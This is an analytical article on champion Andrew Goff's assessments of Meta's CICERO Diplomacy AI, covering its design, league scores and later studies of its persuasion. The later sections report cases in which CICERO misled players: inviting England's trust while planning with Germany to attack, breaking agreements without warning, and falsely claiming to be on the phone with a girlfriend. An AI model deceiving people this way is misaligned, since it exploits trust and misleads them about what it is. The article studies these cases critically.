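# Andrew Goff on how CICERO played and negotiated against people

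## Goff, the game and CICERO's league results

Andrew Goff is an Australian player of the board game Diplomacy who has won its world championship three times. In 2022 he worked with Meta, the company behind Facebook, on CICERO, an AI system that played Diplomacy against people and negotiated with them in written English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (*Science*, December 2022) that CICERO had entered an online league in August 2022 and scored about twice as well as the people it met. Those people did not know that one of the seven players was a program. Goff has since spoken about how CICERO negotiated, what it did well and where it fell short. Few people are better placed to judge, but he is also one of the paper's 26 authors, so he is assessing something he helped to make.

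### How Diplomacy works

Seven players each command one of the powers of Europe in 1901: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet. A player who holds 18 supply centres, a bare majority, wins outright. Russia begins with four units and the other powers with three, so a player must capture many more centres to win, including some in other players' territory.

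Each game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Players first talk in private, two at a time, about whatever they like, such as this turn's orders, an alliance for the next few years, or whether a third player can be trusted. Then everyone writes orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. Agreements are not binding. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong. Players call this standard game full-press Diplomacy to distinguish it from a variant in which nobody may talk.

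Negotiation matters because a player can order one unit to support another, adding its strength to the other's. Suppose a French army in Burgundy attacks a German army in Munich. The strengths are equal, so neither army moves. If an Italian army in neighboring Tyrolia supports the attack, France has a strength of two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. Germany can see this coming and may be asking Austria to support Munich from Bohemia, which would make the strengths equal again. France can't hear that conversation or check whether Italy really wrote the order it promised. If Italy attacks France instead, players call it a stab, which means an attack on someone who was relying on your promise or alliance.

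Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) write in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the technical appendix to the *Science* paper, that a player working alone often makes no progress against another and so has to find partners, each of whom also wants to win.

### Goff's part in the project

Goff won the world championship in Columbus in 2009, Sydney in 2011 and Washington in 2018. He also came third in 2016 and second in 2019, so he was still near the top of the face-to-face game shortly before Meta built CICERO.

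Bakhtin and colleagues credit Goff and two other Diplomacy players, Karthik Konath and Markus Zijlstra, with "Diplomacy expertise and data annotation". Other members of the team developed the algorithms and wrote the paper. The project relied a good deal on annotation, which here means labelling examples by hand. Experts judged messages from 126 game situations, marking whether each one fitted the board, whether it fitted CICERO's plan, and whether it was notably better than an average human's. They labelled 362 more examples to test a filter for nonsense, and 1,013 to test whether another filter could catch messages that contradicted the plan. Diplomacy experts also wrote sample opening messages, which the team fed to the language model to set the style of its own. The credits suggest that Goff, Konath and Zijlstra did much of this work, but don't show who did which part. If so, CICERO's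 messages, which Goff later praised, partly reflect his own taste.

Goff's views come from three sources. The most promotional is Meta's launch material from November 2022. Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero* bills him as a three-time world champion, and in videos on a companion page he discusses the program's patience, focus and empathy. On 8 December 2022 the team took questions on Reddit through a shared account, MetaAI_Official, where Goff signed his answers "AG" or "[Goff]". In 2023 he answered emailed questions from Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site.

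On Reddit, Goff described himself as "someone who isn't an AI specialist" and said that the way the team attacked its problems had blown his mind. So the engineers and their documentation are a better source on why CICERO produced a particular message, though Goff's opinion counts for a lot on whether that message would win over a human ally.

### How CICERO chose its moves and its words

Programs for chess and Go became stronger than any person by playing against themselves. That method is sound in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It can fail in Diplomacy, because a program that has only played copies of itself may develop habits that human allies do not share. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this even when players could not talk. An earlier self-taught agent, superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy, did poorly in games with several people.

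The team trained CICERO on 125,261 human games from the website webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of them included the players' conversations, nearly 13 million messages in all. The system had a planner that chose moves and a language model of 2.7 billion parameters that put plans into words. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022), the post that announced the system on 22 November, divides the process into four steps: predict what everyone will do, refine the prediction and settle on a plan, draft several messages, and filter them.

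The first prediction came from a model that imitated people, based on the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone left the model easy to mislead with false messages. Brown and colleagues describe a position in which it gave a 94% chance to England shipping an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% chance. People write such thanks in human games when a deal exists, so the model predicted as if there were one.

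The planner corrected for this with an algorithm named piKL. It treats each player as trying to maximise

expected score − λ × (divergence from what the imitation model predicts),

where λ is a number that sets how much human habit counts. With a large λ the prediction stays close to what people usually do. With a small one it moves towards whatever earns the most points. CICERO used a smaller λ for picking its own moves than for predicting everybody else's, which left it free to depart from custom when custom was a mistake. It estimated the expected scores with a model that had learned from self-play, and the team held that self-play close to human behaviour too.

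CICERO derived an intent from its plan, consisting of the planned moves for itself and for the player it was addressing. The language model then generated a message from that intent. An intent in which CICERO enters Bulgaria with the other player's support might produce a polite request for that support. CICERO recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest plan. Before any message went out, filters checked it for nonsense, for conflict with the intent, and for revealing information that would lose CICERO points. In live games, the nonsense filters alone rejected 53% of the language model's drafts.

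### The league and its scoring

CICERO played in a league on webDiplomacy from 19 August to 13 October 2022. The league played blitz games, which allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn and stopped at the end of the game year 1908. Each game therefore had at most sixteen rounds of negotiation, and took under two hours. Over 40 games and 72 hours, CICERO played against 82 different people and sent them 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game.

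The team first aimed at games with 24 hours per turn, not blitz. Emily Dinan, one of the lead authors, explained in the MetaAI_Official session that they switched because a single game with such long turns can last for months and they could not have played enough of them. Short turns probably also made the task easier. To keep up, CICERO ran on several machines at once, one for each conversation and another to update its orders, and it could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds.

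Few games of Diplomacy end in an outright win, so the league divided the points using sum-of-squares scoring, in which each player's share is proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they hold at the end. A game that finished with the centres split 12, 8, 6, 4, 2, 2 and 0 would be scored as follows.

| Supply centres at the end | Square | Share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 53.7% |
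| 8 | 64 | 23.9% |
| 6 | 36 | 13.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

The squares add up to 268, so the leader gets 144/268, or 54% of the points, for 35% of the centres. With 18 centres, the leader would have taken all the points. The seven players' shares always add up to 100%, so the average share is 14.3%.

CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, a little better than second place in the example, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta's headline correctly said that CICERO had more than doubled the human average, but the two figures are not independent, because when one player averages 25.8%, the other six must average 12.4%. CICERO scored about 1.8 times an even share.

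CICERO's rank depends on which players the ranking includes. Brown and colleagues list every participant's score, and CICERO placed tenth of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, which is little evidence of skill. Among the 46 participants who played more than once, CICERO placed fourth, which is the basis for the "top 10%" in Meta's announcements. Among the 19 who played five or more games, it placed second.

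Forty games is a small sample for a game with such lopsided scores. Over 280 simulated games against six imitation bots, CICERO's average had a margin of 1.7 points either way. If that margin is a standard error, and if the league games varied about as much, the margin over 40 games would be around 4.5 points. CICERO finished 11.5 points above an even share, so luck is a poor explanation for its success. Its exact rank is much less certain. The one regular who finished ahead of it averaged 35% over eleven games, which is too few to show which of the two was the better player.

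CICERO, playing as "Franz Broseph", also won a tournament held within the league. The win is less impressive than it sounds, because the ranking rule favoured participants who played more games. The event had 21 participants but only eight games, and it ranked people by the average of their best three, with a limit of six games each. Only six of the 21 played five games or more.

### How strong were the opponents?

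Of the 82 people, 37 played CICERO once and two played it eleven times. The median person averaged about 7%, half of an even share, and fourteen scored nothing. Sum-of-squares scoring gives most of the points to one or two players per game, so a few players would often score zero even if all seven were equally good. The low scores therefore don't prove that the field was weak.

Better evidence comes from a league participant. In the Reddit session, edwardzachary785 asked how Meta had found and vetted its players. Specialist-Regret241 replied, claiming to be a poor player who had done better than CICERO in two games and worse in one. This participant had seen a wide range of skill but doubted that anyone in the league ranked at the top of the game, adding that online Diplomacy is too fragmented to be sure. The participant then corrected the comment, saying it had overlooked some people from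 the playtesting and design side who were "pretty good".

Answering for the team, "AM" (evidently Alexander Miller, who helped manage the project) wrote that members of the online Diplomacy community had designed the league, and that it included both newcomers and players with good results in other tournaments. Goff credited Zijlstra, who he said had been "instrumental" in getting people to play many games and ensuring a good balance. He added that players had told him they enjoyed it.

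The two answers are consistent, but only Goff's brings out that Zijlstra, a co-author of the *Science* paper, helped organise the contest that tested the project's own system. Nothing suggests that he skewed the field in CICERO's favour. Still, "good balance" was a judgement made inside the project, and outsiders cannot easily check it because the published list of scores has no names and no ratings from other events. The league does establish that CICERO was well above the average of a mixed group of online blitz players, but its 40 games are little evidence of how CICERO would have done at a table of people like Goff.

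The league's human players were a much harder test than the simulations because friendly messages won them over less easily. Sending as many messages as it did in the league, CICERO averaged 50.4% against six bots that imitated highly rated human players. Brown and colleagues distrust that number, since the bots had learned to associate friendly messages with friendship and were easy to exploit. In later games against people, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, again found CICERO's strategy better than that of its opponents, so its result in the autumn league was not a fluke.

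### What the players knew

The site hid all usernames during games, so players could not recognise CICERO from earlier games, hold a grudge against it or try to exploit a weakness they had noticed before. The rule applied equally to the human players, but it removed the reputations that regular opponents normally build up.

No one told the players that they were facing an AI, though they had some general warning. The owner of webDiplomacy had announced that Meta's research group was paying for improvements to the site, and that the site was working with outside groups on Diplomacy AI. Users could also choose to start games against bots. But league players could not tell from any of this whether a particular opponent was an AI.

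Brown and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players about CICERO. They wanted to see whether it could pass for a person, and they expected that players who knew about it would look for it and treat it differently. This had happened in earlier experiments without talking, where several people said they had tried to pick out the agent in order to attack it. At another Meta event on the site, an entrant who knew that bots were playing watched closely enough to notice a change. In *Paid Tournament Through Meta, Signups Open*, a thread on the webDiplomacy forum, the entrant remarked partway through that the bot seemed different and weaker. The organisers later confirmed that they had swapped in other bots for the second half.

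The secrecy makes the games a better test of CICERO as a negotiator, because people made deals with it, or refused to, on the same terms as with anyone else. No message sent during the 40 games suggested that a player had realized it was a machine. But the score holds only for opponents who were not looking for one. The secrecy also had a downside for the players, who had spent hours bargaining with a research subject they took for a person. After the experiment, the team told all of them that CICERO was an AI, asked permission before publishing anyone's conversations and offered a way to contact the authors.

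Goff commented on a smaller, related question, the chat after each game in which players discuss what happened. CICERO could only play Diplomacy, so it did not take part. Goff told a questioner in the MetaAI_Official session that the team had discussed the problem several times and that "every solution felt like we'd be faking it". He said they could have had a person type the replies, but he saw no point in it. He said the team had taken the most honest approach available in dealing with the community, and that this concern had underpinned the whole project.

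The claim is fair about the chat. A human ghostwriter would have added a second, unnecessary deception, since the game was already over. The claim is harder to accept for the project as a whole, because telling the players beforehand would have been even more honest, and the team decided against that for the sake of the experiment. Not using a ghostwriter may even have carried a small risk for the team. One player said in post-game chat that they suspected one of CICERO's accounts was a bot, but the other players did not pursue it.

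## What Goff praised, and what later games found

Goff praised CICERO's temperament and its way with people. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*, a forum post from launch day, 22 November 2022, reproduces two of his statements. In one, he calls CICERO ruthless, resilient and patient, and says that its dialogue is "direct, but it has some empathy" and that it is "surprisingly human". In the other, he says he is most impressed by "its ability to communicate with empathy and build rapport" while tying this back to its strategic aims. He added on Reddit on 8 December that CICERO does not take revenge.

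The remarks about temperament are the easier ones to check, because they concern how the program chose its moves.

### Patience and revenge

Goff's remark about revenge answered a question about betrayal and forgiveness. Dinan had written in the MetaAI_Official session that many people seek revenge by trying to make another player lose, even when this hurts their own game, whereas CICERO did what was best for itself. Goff agreed, writing that revenge is understandable but doesn't win games, and that "CICERO doesn't get tilted - another thing it shares with strong human players". Tilt is a poker term for playing badly out of anger or frustration.

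This follows fairly directly from the way the planner weighs expected score against human habit. Bakhtin and colleagues write the trade-off as

U = u − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy, the probability of choosing each possible set of orders, and u is the share of the points the player can expect from that policy. The imitation model predicts a person's policy, τ, and λ is again the weight given to human habit. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π × log(π/τ) over all possible sets of orders. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the player favours moves that people seldom make.

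CICERO used a simpler version of this to pick its own orders. It chose the move with the highest value of u + λ · log τ, where u is the move's expected share of the points, τ is the probability the imitation model gives it, and λ is only 0.003. Suppose Austria has just taken a supply centre from CICERO, and the imitation model gives a 60% chance that a person would hit back and a 6% chance that they would go after an easier target elsewhere. Because hitting back is ten times as likely, it gets an advantage of 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007. CICERO will therefore go for the easier target if that raises its expected share of the points by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

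A past attack therefore had little influence. It could make another attack from Austria look more likely, which made defending against Austria prudent. It could also make a counterattack look more like a human move, which gave the small push in the example. Memory limits probably reduced its influence too, since Dinan said the models received only the last few turns of conversation. CICERO was patient for a similar reason. The planner valued a move by its effect on the final score, so a quick gain counted for little if it led to a worse position later.

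Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which CICERO, as France, is stuck in a fight with England. CICERO offers to call it off so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. The researchers then compare its plans after three possible replies:

- England agrees, provided that France withdraws its fleet. CICERO now gives an 85% chance to England leaving the English Channel. It pulls the fleet back and starts moving its armies away from the coast.
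- England refuses to trust someone who has been fighting it all game. CICERO puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.
- England agrees, but only if French armies leave Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws the fleet and leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would expose it too much.

Noam Brown, another lead author, described an exception in the MetaAI_Official session. When every move has the same expected score, for instance because CICERO will lose whatever it does, it plays as people do, which may include retaliating against whoever attacked it. In the formula, u is then equal for all moves, so only the human-likeness term affects the choice. The exception probably also applies when the scores are very close.

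Brown also said that programs trained purely by self-play had failed to anticipate some human habits, including retaliation. CICERO could predict anger in others while mostly ignoring its own losses, which may explain why Goff saw both ruthlessness and empathy in its play.

Never holding a grudge can also hurt a player, because others can cheat that player at less risk. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that people lied to CICERO more often than to one another, and suggested this was because people believed it would not hold grudges. Goff is right that revenge for its own sake wastes units, but the fear of revenge can protect a player, and CICERO could make little use of that protection.

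### Empathy and rapport

The planner had much less effect on CICERO's friendliness, because an intent contained only moves. The friendliness came from the language model, which the team had set to imitate roughly the top fifth of players by rating. The team considered controlling tone through intents as well, but richer intents were harder to label in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

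Some of it also came from people on the project. Experts wrote sample openings, and in one that Bakhtin and colleagues print, Austria tells Germany, "I always like to see Germany doing well as Austria". In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, raters preferred the one generated with such samples 73% of the time. The model tended to copy the style of its own earlier messages, so a warm opening may have made the rest of the conversation warmer too.

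CICERO's requests were more strategic. The planner looked for moves that the other player might plausibly make and that a person might plausibly suggest, then picked the one that most helped CICERO. CICERO also filtered out messages that would lose it points. In 127 test situations, experts 62% of the time preferred the messages that passed this filter to those it rejected, only modestly better than chance.

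The link Goff saw between rapport and strategic aims existed, but only over a short span. CICERO modeled a message's effect on the current turn's moves, but not on a relationship over the rest of the game. People may well have felt a rapport with CICERO even though it did not plan for one.

The project's main evidence on message quality is the expert ratings from 126 game situations. Bakhtin and colleagues compared unfiltered messages from the full system with those from two simpler versions.

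| Version | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably better than an average human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with the conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| With the board and past moves added | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| With intents added (CICERO) | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

The intents did what the team wanted, especially in keeping messages in line with the plan. The last column is weaker evidence because chance could explain the gap between 47 good messages for CICERO and 37 for the version without intents. The raters didn't judge any human messages on the same scale, so the ratings can't show whether CICERO wrote better than people do.

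Two expert players, both co-authors, rated the messages, and they had picked the situations themselves for being interesting. They knew that a program had written every message, but not which version. The appendix doesn't name them, but if Goff was one of the two, the ratings partly reflect the same opinion as his public praise.

The paper also includes two sample conversations. In one, CICERO plays Austria, and Italy asks whether to attack Turkey or head west. CICERO recommends a "lepanto", in which Italy ships an army into Turkish territory, and points out that Turkey has committed its forces against Russia. Italy agrees but says it will need help the following year, and CICERO promises to help. Meta AI comments that the plan suited CICERO because an Italy busy with Turkey would be less tempted to attack Austria.

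In the other conversation, CICERO is France and wants Tunis, which Turkey also claims. It tells Turkey to take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey objects that both are impossible, CICERO spells out a route by sea, and Turkey replies, "hm, you're right". CICERO persuades Turkey mostly by showing it a good move it had missed, rather than by charm. Both conversations are hand-picked and come from test games in which the other player was an author of the paper, so they don't show how often CICERO managed this with strangers.

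### Working with allies

Goff also appears in a Meta video about how CICERO chose and negotiated its alliances. Meta AI (2022) made the stronger claim in its launch post that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The post gives no figure to support this, but the appendix to the *Science* paper has some relevant data on support orders in the 40 league games.

Support is a good test of cooperation because a player who supports another's move must name that move exactly. If the other player does something else, the support is wasted. Bakhtin and colleagues counted these orders for CICERO and for the people it played. They also worked out what CICERO would have ordered at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, and what Diplodocus-High, a leading program for Diplomacy without talking, would have ordered in CICERO's place. The figures are averages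 per game.

| Source of the orders | Supports for other players | Supports that changed the outcome | Supports for another player's move | Supported moves actually played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 6.88 | 1.48 | 4.08 | 2.60 |
| CICERO before the turn's talks | 5.78 | 1.10 | 3.55 | 2.08 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.38 | 0.98 | 3.63 | 1.58 |
| Human players | 6.92 | 1.72 | 4.80 | 3.51 |

The last column is the most informative. It counts supports that a player gave or received, while the column before it counts only those given, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. Talking raised CICERO's coordinated supports by 25%, from 83 to 104 over the 40 games. CICERO had 65% more than Diplodocus-High, which gave plenty of support but often to moves that nobody made. The human players had 35% more than CICERO.

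The comparison can't show who persuaded whom. The researchers changed only CICERO's orders, so some of the improvement may come from CICERO going along with other people's suggestions, which is still a useful skill in an ally. But CICERO coordinated with people less well than they did with each other, and one would expect the opposite, or at least a tie, if people had generally preferred it to human partners.

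### The 2024 games against people

In 2024, Wongkamjan and other university researchers outside Meta published a direct test of CICERO's persuasion. They ran 24 games, with more than 200 hours of human play in total. Each game had two to four people, recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70, and copies of CICERO took the remaining seats. Turns allowed ten minutes of negotiation, twice as long as in Meta's league, and games usually ended after fourteen movement turns. The players knew they were facing a bot but not which powers it controlled.

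To measure persuasion, the researchers needed to know what players planned to do before anyone talked to them, so they asked each person to enter planned moves at the start of the turn and took CICERO's from its intents. A parser trained on 8,878 hand-labelled pieces of Diplomacy conversation then extracted the proposed moves from messages. They counted persuasion as successful if the recipient's final orders contained the suggested move and the original plan did not. For example, if Germany plans to enter the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany.

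The parser made mistakes but was accurate enough to be useful. In a check on about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases the method flagged as persuasion were real, and it found 72% of all real cases.

People and CICERO tried to persuade at about the same rate, in roughly 8% of their messages. Their success differed a good deal.

| Who tried to persuade whom | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% |
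| CICERO to human | 10.9% |
| Human to CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as CICERO at changing another person's plans. The human-to-human figure comes from only about 180 attempts, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. CICERO partly made up for this by sending more messages, about 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a person.

The result may not measure eloquence alone. Players may have discounted advice they suspected came from a bot, whereas nobody in Meta's league had been told to expect one. The method also misses persuasion that doesn't lead to a new move, such as when CICERO reassures a nervous neighbour who then sticks to a peaceful plan. That is close to the skill Goff admired. The parser also looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that took a long conversation to reach.

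The players' own answers fit less well with Goff's talk of rapport. In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they enjoyed talking with the AIs and only 14% agreed. Also, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with other players. Knowing about the bots could have made these answers more negative too, but Goff's "surprisingly human" evidently did not describe most players' experience.

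The researchers also asked players to guess which opponents were CICERO. The average F-score, which combines how many bots a player found with how many guesses were right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. This score is not enough to support Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that CICERO can no longer pass as human among people who know such programs exist. Bots were so common in these games that a player who labelled every opponent a bot would have scored close to 0.8, assuming the score measured how well players identified bots rather than humans. People who had met CICERO before were better at recognising it than newcomers, which is better evidence for the conclusion.

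Even so, CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. That total somewhat overstates its advantage, because its copies held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally strong. But CICERO also averaged more supply centres than the human players with all seven powers. The difference ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria, where CICERO averaged 7.9 and people 1.0.

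### Did CICERO win by talking?

Because CICERO wins so often but persuades so poorly, Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it probably wins through its moves. They support this with a further experiment of 180 games in which CICERO played only against copies of itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could communicate, using either ordinary English, messages restricted to game moves, or random messages taken from old human games.

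The choice of messages made almost no difference. Messages about moves did best, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

This second experiment is weak evidence about games with people, because how well CICERO persuades copies of itself is a poor measure of how well it persuades others. Bakhtin and colleagues had already found that sending more messages to other copies had a negligible effect. Their simulations also suggest that communication has some value even against copies. A CICERO that neither sent nor read messages averaged 10.5% against six normal copies, below the even share of 14.3%. Against six bots that imitated people, going silent cut its score from 32.0% to 13.7%, although those bots were unusually easy to win over with friendly messages.

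Meta didn't run the obvious test of having CICERO play against people silently or with restricted messages. Dinan said in the MetaAI_Official session that such an agent would probably frustrate people, who would refuse to cooperate and quickly spot the AI. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten games with people in which CICERO could send only information about moves, but their paper includes no results from those games.

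CICERO's advantage over people seems to have come mainly from planning. If Dinan is right, it still needed to talk to have any allies, and the league's support figures show that it made some use of its conversations. But Meta's launch post, which presented CICERO as exceptionally effective at negotiating, and Goff's praise for its empathy and rapport both put too much emphasis on how it talked. Goff's account of its patience and even temper is much better supported.

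Goff made these comments well before the 2024 study, and neither he nor the CICERO team appears to have published a reply to it. The two groups had some contact, since Wongkamjan and colleagues thank Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's lead authors, for his insights into how CICERO communicated.

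## Whether CICERO negotiated honestly

Goff has also defended CICERO's honesty. In the Reddit session, Miller wrote that many Diplomacy players lie but that the best do so very rarely, because lying destroys trust. Miller added that CICERO might change its mind and not follow through, but that it did not intentionally lie. Goff agreed in the MetaAI_Official thread that CICERO "only ever 'lied' by accident". He said "you could see when it sent messages it meant them", and that it then changed its plan.

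Goff wrote in emails to Motherboard, which Vice published in 2023, that CICERO played better when it didn't lie, even when that meant telling people outright that it was attacking them. He said it had "learnt" this just as the best human players do. It did not volunteer information, but it usually answered specific questions honestly.

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false when making it. Breaking a promise that was sincere at the time is different, as is withhold­ing something that another player would want to know. Goff denied only that CICERO lied on purpose, and accepted that it changed its plans and withheld information. An opponent can lose a supply centre through any of these. Wongkamjan and colleagues note that some top players deceive people without saying anything untrue, so it may still be dangerous to trust a strong player who rarely lies.

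### How the team built honesty in

The team needed to teach the language model to write messages that matched a plan, using old games in which people had often lied. Suppose England promises to support France into Belgium and then attacks France instead. If the model learned to connect that message with the orders England actually gave, it would learn to write friendly promises while planning an attack. Bakhtin and colleagues got around this in four steps:

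1. They used an automatic lie detector to find situations in which players seemed to be truthful about their orders. They trained a model on these to predict orders from conversation.
2. This model labelled each message in the training games with an intent, meaning the moves the two players would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. It did not see later messages, which might have changed the plan, and the team added an invented message of agreement at the end.
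3. The language model learned to reproduce each human message from its intent, the board and the conversation so far.
4. During play, the planner supplied the intent. For CICERO's own moves in the current turn, this was always what it planned to do at that moment.

In the example, the label on England's message includes the support for France, even though England never ordered it, so the lie becomes an example of how to make a sincere offer. On a small test of whether labels matched the messages' content, the method scored 97% and a simpler one scored 77%.

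The language model could still contradict CICERO's planned moves, so a filter rejected messages that made those moves seem less likely. In a test, the filter caught 65% of contradictory messages. Experts had found that about 7% of unfiltered messages conflicted with the plan. If both rates held in live games, two or three of every hundred drafts would have contradicted the plan and still passed this filter. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO occasionally sent such messages. These were accidents, as Goff said, rather than changes of plan, because they already contradicted the plan when CICERO sent them.

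### Did CICERO learn honesty?

It is mostly misleading to say that CICERO learnt to be honest. Its self-play involved no conversations, because simulating them would have taken too much computation, and its language model learned by imitating people. The team adjusted CICERO's behaviour; CICERO did not adjust it itself after telling lies and losing allies. According to the researchers, in a news report carried by Prasashan, CICERO played worse when it was deceptive, so they filtered it to be more honest. Goff's description of performance improving as CICERO became more "truthy" also sounds like a comparison of successive versions.

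Goff was right that the language model had to overcome many human lies in its training data, but it did so mainly because the researchers had relabelled them.

Goff also told Motherboard that CICERO "learned on its own" not to volunteer information. The engineers had a large part in this too, through a filter against messages likely to hurt CICERO's position. The filter estimated how each draft would change the other players' moves. If CICERO, as France, was about to attack England, a warning would lead the model to expect a better English defence. The attack would then be worth less, so the filter would tend to block the warning. Brown confirmed in the MetaAI_Official session that CICERO might strategically withhold details from a player it was going to attack.

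The language model's imitation of people may also have contributed. People seldom tell a victim that they are about to attack, so the model had few examples to learn from. Bakhtin and colleagues say that hostile plans sometimes gave the model intents unlike those it had trained on. This may be why some versions were as blunt as Goff described.

It is plausible that honesty made CICERO stronger, but the *Science* article includes no games comparing an honest version with one that lied. Its results show only that a largely honest program can do well. Even if the team's internal tests did favour honesty, the reason may be CICERO's limitations rather than the nature of Diplomacy. CICERO had no model of long-term relationships, so it had no good way of working out which lies were worth the lost trust. A person who can judge this might still gain from an occasional lie.

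### Promises and changes of plan

When a new message changed CICERO's plan, nothing in the design required it to warn a player who was relying on the old one. Its earlier promises still had some influence, because the imitation model usually assigned a higher probability to a promised move.

But the planner gave this as little weight as it gave people's tendency to retaliate. If a promise made one move a hundred times as likely as another, the likelier move's advantage was 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014. CICERO would therefore break the promise for any gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points in its expected score. The calculation did not account for the victim remembering the betrayal, which might make a person hesitate.

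CICERO's promises about later turns were even less grounded in its own plans. An intent also included moves for future turns, but these came from a model that imitated people, not from CICERO's planner. In the sample conversation with Italy, for example, CICERO, playing Austria, says it will be happy to help the following year. The promise reflects what a person in Austria's position might do. CICERO had not yet planned its own moves for that year and would choose them afresh when the time came. Goff's statement that CICERO "meant" its messages therefore makes good sense for the current turn's moves, but much less sense for a long alliance.

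Making a promise could even give CICERO a reason to break it. Its planner predicted each player's moves partly from that player's private conversation with CICERO. If CICERO was playing France, and England trusted its promise and seemed likely to leave a supply centre undefended, attacking that centre became more attractive and CICERO could switch to doing so. It would have been sincere in Goff's sense throughout, but it would still have profited from England's trust.

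### The transcripts

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined transcripts from CICERO's games and called CICERO "an expert liar". They were responding to the *Science* paper's description of CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" and to Lewis's statement that it would never intentionally backstab.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. The definition does not depend on whether a program has beliefs or intentions of its own. Goff's defence is about what CICERO was planning when it sent a message, so he and Park could both be right about the same game. Park and colleagues also count a promise as honest only if it is sincere when made and then kept, a strict standard that even a player who openly withdraws a promise would fail.

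Park and colleagues' main example comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France. CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that CICERO cannot have just changed its mind, because it made the agreement with England only after planning the attack with Germany.

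The order of the messages suggests premeditation but does not prove it. Each new message prompted a new plan, so CICERO could have switched from attacking England to defending it and back again. The promise was also conditional on an invasion, whereas an intent was only a list of moves, so the language model could have written the promise without a matching order in the plan. Or the message may have contradicted the plan and passed through the filter anyway. Park and colleagues argue from the messages alone and cite no record of CICERO's intents. Such a record could help decide between these explanations.

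Goff's account fits only if CICERO changed its plan twice. Even then, the account leaves out what matters most to England, which is that CICERO encouraged England to rely on it and then helped Germany exploit that trust. Most players would call this a trick if a person did it. Calling it "premeditated" goes too far, because CICERO had no separate step for deciding to plant a false belief. But the filter that blocked messages likely to hurt its position favoured ones that kept a victim off guard, so the harm to England was not just bad luck.

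Park and colleagues give a second example from the same game. CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both sides keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan explains this one well enough, but CICERO still broke its promise without warning England.

The change-of-plan account works best for a case in which CICERO, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking the human player who controlled Russia. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. If the planner really had predicted a Russian attack, breaking the agreement was a sensible precaution.

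CICERO's explanation is less trustworthy than its change of plan. Intents contained moves but no reasons, and Bakhtin and colleagues list explanations among the things that intents could not properly control. The reply began "To be honest", but the language model may just have produced the kind of excuse a person would give. The same doubt applies to a Meta video that, according to Vice, presents CICERO as apologising for its attacks and explaining its tactical reasons.

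The last case concerns what CICERO said about itself, not about its plans. Its infrastructure failed for ten minutes, and when CICERO returned, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have increased the player's trust in CICERO as an apparently human opponent.

The statement was false when CICERO sent it, so a later change of plan can't excuse it. "By accident" is a better description, since the language model was imitating how people explain an absence and no part of CICERO had decided to hide the truth. But the player had asked sincerely, hadn't been told about the AI, and got a false answer. The team had designed CICERO to be honest about its moves, and that design didn't cover questions about a player's private life.

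### The replies

Park told the reporter Hillel Aron, in *AI already ‘skilled’ at deception; should we be worried?*, that the paper's claim of honesty had seemed "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". Park reasoned that because betraying allies at the right moment is an advantage in Diplomacy, a program that played so well was unlikely to be largely honest. Goff, who has won three world titles, believes nearly the opposite about what wins games. Their disagreement is partly about words, because an ally can attack at the right moment without having lied beforehand. CICERO's design made that kind of betrayal easy.

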